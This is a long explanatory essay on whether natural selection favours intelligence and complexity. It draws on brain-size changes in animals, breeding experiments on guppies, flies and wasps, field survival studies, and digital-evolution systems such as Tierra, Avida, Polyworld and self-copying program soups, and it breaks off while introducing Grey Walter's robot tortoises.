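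Australia's feral pigs have brains about 14% smaller than those of wild boars, although their ancestors escaped or were released up to two centuries ago. Farm animals' smaller brains are commonly attributed to people feeding and protecting them, which reduces their need for intelligence. If that is the cause, pigs that return to the wild should regain larger brains, as Cucchi and colleagues expected. Food shortages and drought may have kept the feral pigs' brains small. However, wild boars that grew up in captivity did not have smaller brains, so an easy life did not shrink the brain within a lifetime. Breeding for fast growth and meat is at least as good an explanation for the domestic pig's smaller brain as a lack of problems to solve.

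The brains of certain shrews, stoats and moles shrink by up to 25% each autumn and regrow in spring, a change known as Dehnel's phenomenon. While their brains are smaller, the animals perform worse on cognitive tasks, but they need less food during winter. These lineages have kept the ability to grow the larger brain, so the seasonal shrinkage is not evidence of a long-term decline.

Sea squirts are often wrongly listed among animals that give up their brains. The swimming larva settles on a rock and digests much of its brain as it changes into an adult, but it then grows a new, larger one. The popular story that it eats its brain and lives without one from then on omits this regrowth.

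### Success with a very small genome

Some of the most abundant organisms on Earth have become simpler without becoming parasites. The ocean bacterium *Pelagibacter* has about 1.3 million letters of DNA and about 1,350 genes, while *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes. *Pelagibacter* and its relatives make up about a third of microbial cells in some surface waters.

Genome streamlining is the loss of unneeded DNA through selection. DNA contains nitrogen and phosphorus, which are scarce in the open sea, so a cell with less DNA needs slightly less of both to divide. Losing one gene gives only a tiny advantage, which chance would usually outweigh in a small population, but *Pelagibacter* populations are so large that selection can still spread the change. Bacteria that live inside insects often have small genomes too, but this is because their populations are small enough for useful genes to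 decay by chance.

*Pelagibacter* has relatively few genes for sensing and responding to its surroundings. This fits life in open water, which changes less than an animal's gut, and matches the models in which a fixed response does better than sensing when conditions are steady. Its abundance shows how well a simple organism can spread, but isn't evidence about how selection acts on animals that already have brains, because a bacterium has no neurons for selection to remove.

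### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Despite these losses, complex cognition has evolved repeatedly. Crows and parrots solve problems that also challenge apes, yet the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived over 300 million years ago. The 2025 research on embryos of chickens, mice and geckos suggests that birds and mammals evolved their similar circuits separately. Octopuses are much more distantly related to both, and most of their neurons are in their arms. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) describes large brains in several mammal groups that have evolved separately for a long time, including whales and dolphins.

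A 2026 study by DeMay-Pouliot and colleagues, summarised by Raia and Melchionna, compared the cerebellums of 51 primate species and found parallel changes even within the primates. The cerebellum lies at the back of the brain and is best known for coordinating movement, but one part, Crus I, is closely linked to regions involved in planning. Crus I roughly doubled in size in two groups of American monkeys, one containing capuchins and the other spider monkeys. It expanded separately in the monkeys of Africa and Asia, and further still in apes and then humans. A nearby region that mainly controls movement did not show the same pattern. Across species, the relative size of Crus I accounted for about half of the variation in general intelligence and about 80% in self-control.

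These cases are less independent of each other than crows and octopuses are. All the monkeys inherited the same cerebellum from a common ancestor, and expanding an existing part is probably much easier than evolving a new one. Even birds, mammals and octopuses, which evolved large, complicated brains separately, all started with neurons. Lineages without suitable parts might never evolve such brains. Raia and Melchionna also describe a comparison of 201 species of reptiles, birds and mammals, in which large shifts in how fast neuron numbers evolved were very rare and mostly ancient. Lizards, snakes and turtles have kept fairly low numbers of neurons across a wide range of body sizes.

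The kind of intelligence that solves puzzles and uses tools has evolved repeatedly, in crows, parrots, apes, whales and octopuses. This is strong evidence against one of Mayr's two explanations for the rarity of intelligence, because an ability that has appeared so often cannot be extraordinarily difficult to evolve once animals have neurons. Civilisation may still be that difficult, since it has appeared only once, and humans would observe that one case however unlikely it was.

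The separate evolution of high intelligence in several lineages is weaker evidence that selection usually favours intelligence. In the model with a floor, 13 lineages in 1,000 separately reach ten or higher after 16 steps without any bias. Distinguishing a passive trend from a driven one therefore requires also counting the lineages that stayed where they were or went down, as Venditti and colleagues did for mammals. No one has done this for molluscs, which include both the octopus and the headless oyster.

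## Breeding experiments and survival studies in animals

Even a full count of the lineages whose brains grew or shrank would not explain why they changed. For example, mammals with large brains for their size also tend to breed slowly, which itself affects survival. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, adds that comparisons between species often rely on different behaviours in each species, and that they show the results of evolution rather than the process.

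A breeding experiment avoids most of these problems. Biologists divide one population into groups at random, keep the groups under the same conditions and vary only which animals become parents. If the groups later differ in lifespan, the cause is either the choice of parents or chance. Because a gene can become common in a small population by chance, experimenters breed several separate lines in each direction and check whether lines bred in the same direction change in the same way. But parents chosen for one trait also pass on neighbouring genes, so animals bred for larger brains may also differ in ways that brain size did not cause.

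### Guppies bred for large and small brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies, which are small tropical fish, for large or small brains relative to their bodies. Because they could not weigh the brain of a living guppy, they let each pair have at least two broods before killing and dissecting the parents (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, 2015). From every 75 pairs, they selected the 15 with the largest brains for their body length and the 15 with the smallest, and bred the next generation of each line from their young. They did this in three separate populations, producing three large-brained lines and three small-brained lines.

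The lines diverged quickly because relative brain size in guppies has a heritability of about 0.63. Breeders predict the change in one generation with a simple equation:

change in the offspring's average = heritability × the chosen parents' difference from the average

If the chosen parents have brains 4% larger than average, their young should have brains about 2.5% larger than average. If a second line is bred for smaller brains and changes at the same rate, the gap between the lines should grow by about 5 percentage points per generation. The actual gap was 9% after two generations. By the fifth, it was about 15%, and the large-brained fish had about 12% more neurons than the small-brained fish.

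In the first learning test, food always appeared beside the card with a set number of symbols, either two or four. The researchers then removed the food and recorded which card each fish swam to. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones. According to National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal costs of big brains*, males did not differ in this way. But in Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), *A larger brain confers a benefit*, large-brained males were faster than small-brained males at learning a maze that led to females.

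The biologists Healy and Rowe doubted that the number test had measured learning. Small-brained fish might have eaten less during training, and so had fewer chances to connect the card with food. Large-brained fish might have been hungrier, seen the symbols better or preferred four symbols from the start. Healy and Rowe also objected that the symbols changed size between training and testing.

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that the fish got no other food and all ate every day. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference for four symbols. The large brains had the same proportions as the small ones, with no sign of a shift towards vision. The researchers had changed the symbol size to stop the fish from choosing by size instead of number.

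The reply deals well with the objection about opportunity to learn, but less well with the one about hunger. In a later feeding test, large-brained females ate about 47 pellets per meal and small-brained females about 37. The difference could easily have been chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real difference in appetite. The maze experiment answers Healy and Rowe better, because hunger can't explain why large-brained males learned faster when the reward was a mate.

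Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, gave 96 females a harder problem. Each fish learned which of two discs, one red and one yellow, it could push aside to reach food. The researchers swapped the colours every 30 trials, ten times in all. An animal that grasps the pattern can switch after a single mistake. Neither the large-brained nor the small-brained females learned to do this, and both groups made more errors as the swaps went on. Within each round, the large-brained females improved faster. They also made more mistakes on the first trial after each swap, which followed a two-day break. Both groups had finished the previous round at about the same level, which suggests that the large-brained females remembered the old colour better. Larger brains seem to have improved learning and memory without giving the fish a new way to solve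 the problem.

The large-brained fish also had smaller guts (8% smaller in females and 20% in males) and produced 19% fewer offspring. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) looked for ways the fish might make up for a smaller gut, but found no clear sign that large-brained fish ate more or digested their food better. Large-brained females grew more slowly when young but reached the same adult size.

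Karin Isler, who studies brain evolution, told National Geographic that the guppy results were the strongest evidence yet that brain size directly affects cognitive ability within a species. Leslie Aiello, who helped propose that human ancestors gave up gut tissue for brain tissue, was wary of extending the result to other animals, since different species may make different trade-offs.

### Fruit flies bred for learning

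In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) selected flies for their ability to learn. The flies could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the two contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid but cannot smell. The experimenters then replaced both with fresh jelly without quinine. They bred the next generation from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter, between six and nine hours after the start. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an inherited preference for orange would help in one generation and do harm in the next. Eight populations evolved this way, while eight control populations were never exposed to quinine.

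In this design, selection acts on the drawbacks of learning as well as its benefits. A fly could also leave more descendants by laying more eggs on both fruits, so better learning could spread only if it did not reduce egg-laying too much. The guppy breeders, by contrast, chose parents by brain size, so they would have kept large brains even if these harmed the fish, as long as the fish could still breed.

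From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies clearly avoided the fruit that had been bitter. Kawecki reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that they learned faster than control flies and still showed a preference three hours after training, while control flies lost most of theirs within an hour. They also did better on a test in which a smell warned of violent shaking. The flies had therefore become better at linking smells with unpleasant events in general, but this is only one kind of learning.

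*A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) reports that the larvae of flies bred for better learning competed less well than those of control flies. The larvae had this disadvantage whether or not they ever learned anything as adults. Using the ability also reduced egg-laying, as flies that faced a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than flies with nothing to learn. The selected flies also had shorter lives.

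Some of the same genes probably affect both learning and lifespan. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies from lines bred for long life had almost 40% poorer learning when young, though the difference disappeared with age. This is good evidence against the possibility that a neighbouring gene shortened the fast learners' lives by accident, because breeding for long life would not then be expected to impair learning.

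Kawecki uses how quickly the flies improved to ask why they were not better learners already. One explanation is that the disadvantages of better learning in the wild are at least as great as its benefits. This fits the evidence better than a lack of genetic variation, though nobody has measured those disadvantages in wild flies. A lack of variation is unlikely because an ordinary wild population contained enough for a large improvement in 15 generations, which flies can go through in about seven months. However, an experiment that selected flies directly for avoiding a smell paired with shaking produced no improvement.

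Competition for mates may help maintain flies' ability to learn. The New York Times (2014) describes an experiment in which Hollis and Kawecki forced male flies into monogamy, and after a few dozen generations the flies were worse at learning. In another experiment, groups of flies in which males and females mixed for two weeks in every generation became better at recognising unreceptive females than groups in which they mixed for only 18 hours.

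### When experience is unreliable

In Mery and Kawecki's experiment, experience was always reliable, because the fruit that had been bitter was always the wrong choice later. In a 2009 experiment on fruit flies that ran for 30 generations, Dunlap and Stephens varied how often a fly's experience pointed to the right choice and, separately, how often the same choice was right from one generation to the next. Learning evolved when experience was reliable and the best choice was hard to predict, while selection worked against learning when experience was unreliable and the best choice was predictable. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, count the result as support for theories such as Stephens's 1991 model.

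The break-even rule shows why both conditions matter. Suppose quinine marks the wrong fruit 90% of the time, and orange is the right fruit in 60% of generations. A fly that learns is right 90% of the time and one that always picks orange is right 60% of the time, so the fly that learns does better unless learning greatly lowers its fitness. If quinine instead marks the wrong fruit 60% of the time and orange is right in 90% of generations, the fly that always picks orange does better even if learning doesn't lower fitness at all.

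Selection can also improve one kind of learning while weakening another. In a later experiment that ran for 40 generations, some fly populations lived where quinine was reliably paired with a smell but not with a colour. These flies became better at learning about smells and worse at learning about colours, so it would be misleading to call them simply more or less intelligent.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, tested whether learning would evolve even if the same fruit were always the right choice. Mery reports that learning improved, though one might expect a fixed preference to evolve instead. This is probably because a strong inherited preference takes many generations to evolve, and a fly without one can still benefit from learning. Learning sped up the evolution of the inherited preference in some conditions and slowed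 it in others. The experiment does not show whether learning would last once the preference was strong.

### Wasps with little sign of a cost

Liefting and colleagues looked for drawbacks of fast learning in a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. They used four lines bred for fast learning and four control lines. Each wasp spent an hour with pupae on blue or yellow paper, and a day later it chose between the two colours. After ten generations of selection, the share of correct choices had risen from about 62% to 67%.

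The fast-learning wasps did not differ significantly from the controls in lifespan, fat reserves, body size, number of eggs or number of offspring. Earlier work had also found no difference in brain size. Better memory after one day did not weaken memory over the next four. The experimenters both counted eggs and let the wasps breed, so the results are good evidence that better learning need not reduce fertility.

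The evidence on lifespan is weaker. The estimated death rate was 22% higher in the fast learners, but the uncertainty ranged from 12% lower to 69% higher, so a substantial reduction in survival can't be ruled out. The wasps had also gained only about five percentage points in accuracy, so any harm from the improvement might be small and hard to detect. The experiment did not test competition between larvae, where the flies had done worse.

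Liefting and colleagues also stopped selecting some of the lines to see whether the wasps would lose their learning advantage. If fast learning greatly reduced survival or reproduction, the advantage should have disappeared quickly. After 22 generations, these wasps still learned better than the controls, but less well than lines that the researchers had continued to select every six or seven generations. They infer that fast learning slightly reduces survival or reproduction. However, the occasional selection may have further improved learning in the other lines, so the gap does not prove that learning declined in the lines they stopped selecting.

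### What kills the animal

An animal bred for a larger brain may die sooner of old age but escape more predators. Researchers can compare these effects in the guppy lines. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies in individual tanks with plenty of food and no predators. The small-brained fish lived for an average of 1,274 days and the large-brained fish for 1,044. The difference appeared in all three pairs of lines. The researchers did not determine what the fish died of, but they suggest that a larger brain leaves less energy for repairing the body.

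The predator experiment used six artificial streams, each stocked with 800 guppies. Seven weeks later, each stream received one pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies in the wild. After 13 weeks with the predator, about 50% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. Large-brained males did not survive better than small-brained males (38% compared with 40%, a difference that chance could easily explain). This is probably because large-brained males in these lines are also more colourful, which attracts females but makes them easier for predators to see.

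A shorter natural lifespan would hardly matter in such a stream. If predators killed half the adults every 13 weeks, fewer than one in 300 nine-month-old guppies would live to 1,044 days. In a pool without predators, the ability to escape them would be useless, and slower ageing could be an advantage.

Having fewer offspring matters in both places. After the 13 weeks, the streams held about 15% more large-brained females than small-brained ones for the same starting number. If each large-brained female produced 19% fewer young, the large-brained group would produce about 7% fewer in total than the small-brained group. After another 13 weeks at the same death rates, it would produce about 7% more. This calculation is rough because the survival and fertility figures come from different experiments, but it shows that a real survival advantage may be too small or too brief to make up for the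 lower fertility of large-brained females.

Survival is only part of fitness in other animals too. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) mention in *The quick are the dead* that male worms bred to learn smells better were less likely to survive but fathered more offspring.

Madden and colleagues studied pheasants. They raised chicks from one day old and taught them which covered wells held a mealworm, using position as the clue in one year and colour in the next, then reversed the rule. At ten weeks old, the birds went into an open-topped pen from which they could fly into the surrounding farmland. Of the 154 birds in the analysis, 76 were alive 60 days later. The survivors had been about 30% slower than the other birds to learn the reversed rule. For the original rule, fast learners survived better if they were heavy, but slow learners survived better if they were light.

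The farmland had feeders that were always full, so a pheasant could stick to one, get enough food and meet fewer foxes. Madden and colleagues therefore suggest that flexibility harmed birds by encouraging them to wander. This is plausible, but their data do not strongly support it. Fast reversers were slightly more exploratory as chicks, but exploratory chicks were not more likely to die, and fast reversers did not visit significantly more feeders. When the researchers analysed the two years separately, the link between reversal speed and survival was statistically significant in only one.

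Another problem is that each bird's learning score was its improvement between its first 15 choices and its last 15. A bird that had learned the original rule well would make many mistakes at the start of the reversal, so it had more room to improve. Some "fast reversers" may therefore simply have remembered the first rule better.

Other field studies have linked better test performance to survival or reproductive success. Striped mice that escaped quickly from a maze were more likely to survive until the breeding season, and female Australian magpies with higher scores across four tasks had greater reproductive success. According to Nautilus, mouse lemurs' performance on cognitive tests also predicts their survival. But spotted bowerbirds that did well on six tasks had no more mating success than others, and bumblebees that learned quickly had shorter lives. Male prairie voles with signs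 of poor spatial memory get lost, wander and meet more females.

Positive results are more common in this research, but that is weak evidence that selection usually favours intelligence. A healthy, well-fed animal may both learn faster and live longer, without either causing the other. Madden and colleagues also suspect that calling slow learning "poor" performance discourages researchers from looking for its advantages or publishing them. Breeding experiments avoid the first problem, and they have found disadvantages of greater intelligence in guppies and flies, but little sign of any in wasps.

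The covariance between intelligence and number of offspring in the Price equation can thus be positive in one place and negative in another, even for the same species. A larger brain helps a female guppy if predators are the main danger and the brain's advantage lasts long enough to make up for her smaller broods. If few guppies die young, a female with the same brain has fewer offspring and a shorter life.

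## Evolution experiments with RNA and computer programs

Guppies and flies take weeks or months to breed, so selection experiments on them are slow. Some molecules and computer programs multiply in minutes or less, and the experimenter decides what they must do to leave copies. Experiments on them should be a good test of whether selection generally favours more elaborate organisms.

Most of these experiments measure complexity, which is roughly how many different parts or steps something has and how much they depend on one another. Greater complexity is evidence of greater intelligence only if the extra parts help a system use information to solve problems. A mechanical clock, for example, is far more complex than a thermostat, but it doesn't respond to its surroundings as a thermostat does.

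### Spiegelman's RNA

The virus Qβ infects bacteria and keeps its genes in a strand of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. This RNA normally has to carry the genes for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman put the RNA in a test tube with the finished enzyme and the building blocks of RNA, so it no longer needed those genes.

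After 20 minutes they moved about a twelfth of the mixture to a fresh tube and let copying restart. They made 74 transfers, shortening the interval in stages to 5 minutes so that the fastest copiers always had the advantage. Under this procedure, a small difference in speed soon matters. If the original RNA doubles every 5 minutes and a shorter variant every 4, then in 20 minutes the original multiplies 16-fold and the variant 32-fold. A variant that starts as one molecule in a thousand therefore catches up after ten transfers.

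By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its sequence. Linda Hall Library says it shrank from 4,200 bases to about 700. The tubes had stopped producing infectious RNA after the fourth transfer. The final variant made RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight. Since each molecule was only 17% of the original length, it made about 15 times as many new molecules per minute.

Selection favoured only faster copying, and complexity fell. The variant must still have kept whatever the enzyme needs, because random fragments of the viral RNA cannot complete the copying process. The experimenters also supplied the enzyme, and outside the tube the variant could not have made a coat or travelled to a new bacterium. The experiment is good evidence that selection removes parts that are no longer useful, but it is no evidence about intelligence, because a strand of RNA in a tube has hardly any behaviour.

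### Parasites in Tierra

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built to let programs evolve without a goal. Its memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions, which finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory of that size and copies itself there. Each program gets a slice of processor time in turn. Once the memory is 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make errors. Random changes to the code serve as mutations.

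Changing one bit in the ancestor can create a parasite. The change makes the program treat the start of its copying code as its own end, so it measures its length as 45 instructions and leaves the copying code out of its offspring. This offspring, the parasite, cannot copy itself alone. But Tierra lets programs run each other's code and only stops them from overwriting it, so the parasite uses the copying code of a full-length program nearby.

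Hosts of 79 instructions that resisted these parasites evolved, followed by a parasite of 51 instructions that overcame the resistance. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, drove the parasites extinct by capturing the processor time of any parasite that ran their code and using it to copy themselves. Their descendants included programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside similar programs. Cheats of 27 instructions then placed themselves between these programs and exploited them.

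The relationships between programs thus became much more complicated, while most programs became shorter. One exception, which evolved in a very long run, copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, and so spent less time checking whether it had finished. This was a clever change, but the program still did nothing except copy itself.

The length of the programs depended heavily on how Ray shared out processor time. Copying a program of 160 instructions takes about twice as many steps as copying one of 80. If both get the same number of steps per turn, the shorter one has about twice as many offspring. If each gets steps in proportion to its length, length alone gives neither an advantage. If long programs get more than that, they have more offspring than short ones.

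Rules that favoured short programs produced many small parasites. When the rules favoured long programs, lengths usually rose to a plateau in the upper hundreds, though in one run they passed 23,000. Under the neutral rule, programs stayed at eighty-odd instructions for up to 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800 and remained there. A single setting could therefore reverse the trend in length, and someone who saw only one kind of run might have mistaken its result for a law of evolution.

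### Rewards for logic in Avida

Avida is a similar world of self-copying programs, but its programs can get extra processor time by performing logic functions. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), the ancestor had 50 instructions, only 15 of which it needed to copy itself. Programs received processor time in proportion to their length, which removed the usual advantage of being short. They received more if they read strings of 32 ones and zeros and produced the right output for any of nine logic functions.

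The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Avida's only logic instruction is NAND, which outputs a 0 wherever both strings have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else, so a program needs at least five NANDs to perform EQU. Performing either of the two easiest functions doubled a program's processor time, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. These rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions got more than 33 million times as much processor time as an equally long program that performed none.

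EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the experimenters also rewarded simpler functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. Thelack of success in the second group was not due to fewer attempts, as its populations tried about 21.5 million different genotypes on average, compared with 12.2 million in the first. Without rewards for the simpler functions, selection did not preserve them, and EQU could not evolve from them. EQU still evolved in 34% of populations when the experimenters withheld rewards for one or two simpler functions, so no particular one was essential.

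In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced every step leading to EQU. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for the task. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had cut fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that earlier mutation. A complex ability can therefore depend on a change that was harmful when it first appeared.

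The experimenters decided in advance to reward computation. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that first produced EQU would have been harmful without the reward for EQU, because it impaired other functions or copying. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they "stacked the deck", and reply that Darwin's theory requires useful intermediate steps. This is a good defence of the claim that selection can build complex features, but it doesn't show how often nature rewards each step towards greater intelligence.

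The experiment also rewarded only nine functions. A program that performed all nine could still benefit from copying itself more efficiently, but it would have received no reward for a tenth function. EQU requires real information processing, but the programs performed it by a fixed procedure. Over generations, they became more capable at a short list of tasks, but no program learned anything during its life.

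### Selection and chance in Polyworld

Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, tested whether selection caused a rise in complexity by rerunning simulated evolution with selection switched off. They used Polyworld, a simulated landscape in which creatures eat, fight and mate. Each creature's brain is a small neural network that receives an image of the creature's surroundings and controls its movements. The network's connections change with use, and genes set its size, wiring and learning rate.

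The researchers ran ten simulations of about 400 generations each and recorded the time of every birth and death. They then repeated each simulation from the same starting point, with births and deaths at the same times, but chose at random which creatures reproduced and which died. Mutation continued as before, but being good at finding food no longer led to more offspring.

They measured the complexity of a brain's activity with the formula

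C = H(all neurons) − Σ H(one neuron, given all the others)

H is entropy, or unpredictability measured in bits, and the sum runs over all the neurons. Suppose a brain has three neurons, each of which is on half the time. If they fire independently, C is 3 − 3 = 0. If they always fire together, C is 1 − 0 = 1. If the first two are independent and the third fires exactly when they differ, C is 2 − 0 = 2. The measure is high when neurons do different things but still depend on each other, and it doesn't take into account whether the creature finds food.

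For roughly the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without. The first creatures could not reproduce fast enough to sustain their numbers, so their descendants had to improve or die out. Complexity then levelled off in the selected populations, while random change continued to raise it in the unselected ones. The unselected populations had become more complex by about step 7,000 and remained so, with an average complexity of about 0.33 compared with 0.275.

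Yaeger and colleagues argue that the plateau arose because the creatures had found a way of life that was "good enough", so most further changes were harmful and selection removed them. But in three of the ten runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a new behaviour had spread. A plateau may therefore last only until a lineage happens to evolve something better, and 400 generations is a short time for that to happen.

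The unselected populations clearly show a passive trend, since they began with nearly the simplest possible brains and spread upward in complexity by chance. They also show that a more complex brain is not necessarily more useful. Their brains ended up more complex on average than those of the selected creatures, even though behaving well never helped any of their creatures leave more offspring.

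Breeder selection reliably raises the score it selects for, but may not produce the behavior the breeder wants. In preliminary experiments, the researchers selected directly for complexity and raised it to about 0.9, but the creatures just spun around. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many similar cases. In one, people tried to evolve creatures that could walk and got tall ones that fell over and somersaulted.

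### Slower and more complex copiers in Stringmol

In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) found that individual programs can become more complex even when only copying is rewarded. In their system, Stringmol, a program copies other programs that bind to it, one instruction at a time, but does not copy itself. Shorter programs take less time to copy, so one might expect programs to shrink, as the RNA did in Spiegelman's tubes.

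Short parasites appeared almost immediately. They could bind to other programs and be copied, but could no longer copy anything in return. Of 20 populations run on a grid where programs met only their neighbours, 12 died out. In the eight that survived, programs mostly became shorter at first, but later their length and the time they took to copy generally increased.

In the run that the researchers examined most closely, the copiers evolved to overwrite themselves with their own code before copying a partner. This slows the copying of both copiers and parasites, but it reduces the parasites' relative advantage. Suppose a copier takes 100 steps to copy another copier and 50 to copy a parasite, so that parasites multiply twice as fast. Adding a 50-step delay to every copy raises the times to 150 and 100, so parasites multiply only one and a half times as fast. Later copiers could also distinguish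 their own kind from parasites and did not copy the parasites. One of them needed 262 steps to copy its own kind, compared with 230 for the original program.

This is good evidence that competition between copiers does not always favour the simplest. Distinguishing relatives from parasites also uses information, so the extra complexity brought a small gain in something like intelligence, though the response was fixed. But complexity did not keep rising. When the copiers had almost eliminated the parasites, they could lose their defences and become shorter again, until new parasites appeared. Because 12 populations went extinct, a biologist who could study only the eight survivors would overestimate how reliably parasites lead to complexity.

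### Programs that arise from random code

Ray, Lenski and Hickinbotham each started with a program that people had written. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In each round, the computer joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and separated them again. Some instructions copy a single byte, but none copies a whole program. The researchers set no task, yet self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of runs.

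The researchers' measure of complexity jumped when this happened. It compares how unpredictable the individual bytes are with how far a standard program can compress the whole collection. Random bytes score about zero. A collection full of copies of one varied string scores high, because the compressor needs to store the string only once. The jump therefore indicates successful copying, and it would occur even if the program that spread could do nothing but copy itself.

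Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that self-copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other. A later study by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), which included two of the same researchers, undermined this explanation. In *BFF*, they used a direct test for self-copying and counted how many programs each method went through before one passed.

| Source of programs | Average number tried |
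|---|---:|
| Programs that run and rewrite each other | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |

A self-copier still needed interaction to spread, but the first one could arise by chance, so its appearance is poor evidence that complexity builds up step by step in these worlds.

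In some simulated worlds, better copiers did replace earlier ones. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran experiments using the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor. The first self-copying programs moved two bytes at a time, and later ones used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The later programs were better at copying, the only ability that affected their survival. The researchers left open how much complexity could eventually arise.

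Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added a reward for doing mathematics. They divided 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate, such as x² + 3x. A program that passed a test had a 100% chance of interacting with another program, minus any deduction for running time, while one that failed had a 30% chance. Programs still had to copy themselves during the interaction.

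The first self-copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. More compact copiers later replaced them and left room for mathematics. The compact copiers would have taken over even without the tasks, because they survived mutation better, but the reward sped up their spread.

Solving the harder polynomials then depended on contact between groups. Isolated groups solved only polynomials without squares or higher powers. When 5% of interactions drew a partner from the whole population, solutions to easy problems spread and became starting points for harder ones. Raising this share to 50% hindered progress. Cicala and colleagues also gave a single problem each to populations 32 times as large as one group, and these populations solved at most 15 of the 32 problems. As with EQU in Avida, rewards for easier problems along the way were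 more useful than a large reward for the final answer.

The deduction for running time worked as follows. A successful program that took k steps got a chance to interact with probability

1 − 0.3 × k/512

A program that ran for 256 steps had an 85% chance, and one that stopped after 50 had a 97% chance. Many programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs with such deductions, programs also used a number in the processor as a cue. The number was usually above zero during tests and always zero during interactions, so a program could stop early in a test and still have time to copy itself later. This very simple kind of sensing evolved because it reduced deductions that mattered for reproduction.

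Language models can also replace random mutation. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses them to suggest changes to a program, runs the new versions through an automatic test and builds on the best ones. The users choose the test, so this is breeder selection, and there is good reason to expect progress on whatever they can score. But because the suggestions come from models trained on human writing and code, the results are weak evidence about what selection achieves with random mutation.

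### Limits of small closed worlds

All these worlds are small. Tierra's memory has room for at most 75 programs of 800 instructions, so if programs kept getting longer, there would be room for hardly any competitors. Cicala and colleagues report that their 32-byte limit restricted the solutions that could evolve. Avida rewarded only nine functions, and Polyworld had one simple landscape. Yaeger and colleagues expect richer surroundings to produce more complex brains, which is plausible but needs a separate experiment. A plateau in such a small world is weak evidence that evolution would also level off in a forest or an ocean, where each new species can create opportunities for others.

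The environments in these experiments also supply much of what copying requires. Spiegelman's RNA had a ready-made enzyme, and the Z80 programs had an instruction that copies a block of memory. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts self-copying programs with the self-reproducing patterns designed by the mathematician John von Neumann, which contain their own machinery for building a copy. Organisms also have to maintain such machinery, so the complexity needed for survival depends on how much the surroundings supply.

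Whether complexity appears to rise or fall can depend on how it is measured. Yaeger and colleagues discuss Christoph Adami's measure, which is the amount of information a population's genes contain about its environment. By that measure, complexity always rises in asexual Avida populations that live in one unchanging environment. But the calculation uses genetic uniformity as evidence of this information, so it gave an extremely high value at the start of Polyworld, when all the creatures were identical and none could sustain a population.

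A better test of intelligence would give evolved programs kinds of problems that their ancestors were never rewarded for solving. A program that calculates x² + 3x correctly for every whole number from 0 to 15 meets Cicala and colleagues' standard for solving its task. It may still be unable to calculate any other polynomial, and selection in its group would not favor programs that calculate others better.

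## Robots that work and persist with little computation

A simulated world supplies its programs with memory and processor time, but a robot has to move a real body that can get stuck, using a battery that goes flat. A robot's surroundings can also make its task easier, since a robot that can detect a wall doesn't need to remember where the wall is. Engineers have used very simple robots for more than 75 years to find out how much useful behaviour is possible when robots rely on their surroundings in this way.

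### Walter's tortoises

In 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter showed the press two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, which Walter called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a drive motor, a steering motor and a shell that closed a switch when something pushed it. Two vacuum tubes controlled each robot, and Walter counted them as two neurons, according to IEEE Spectrum. Walter wanted to test whether complicated behaviour depends more on how richly a brain's parts connect than on how many there are.

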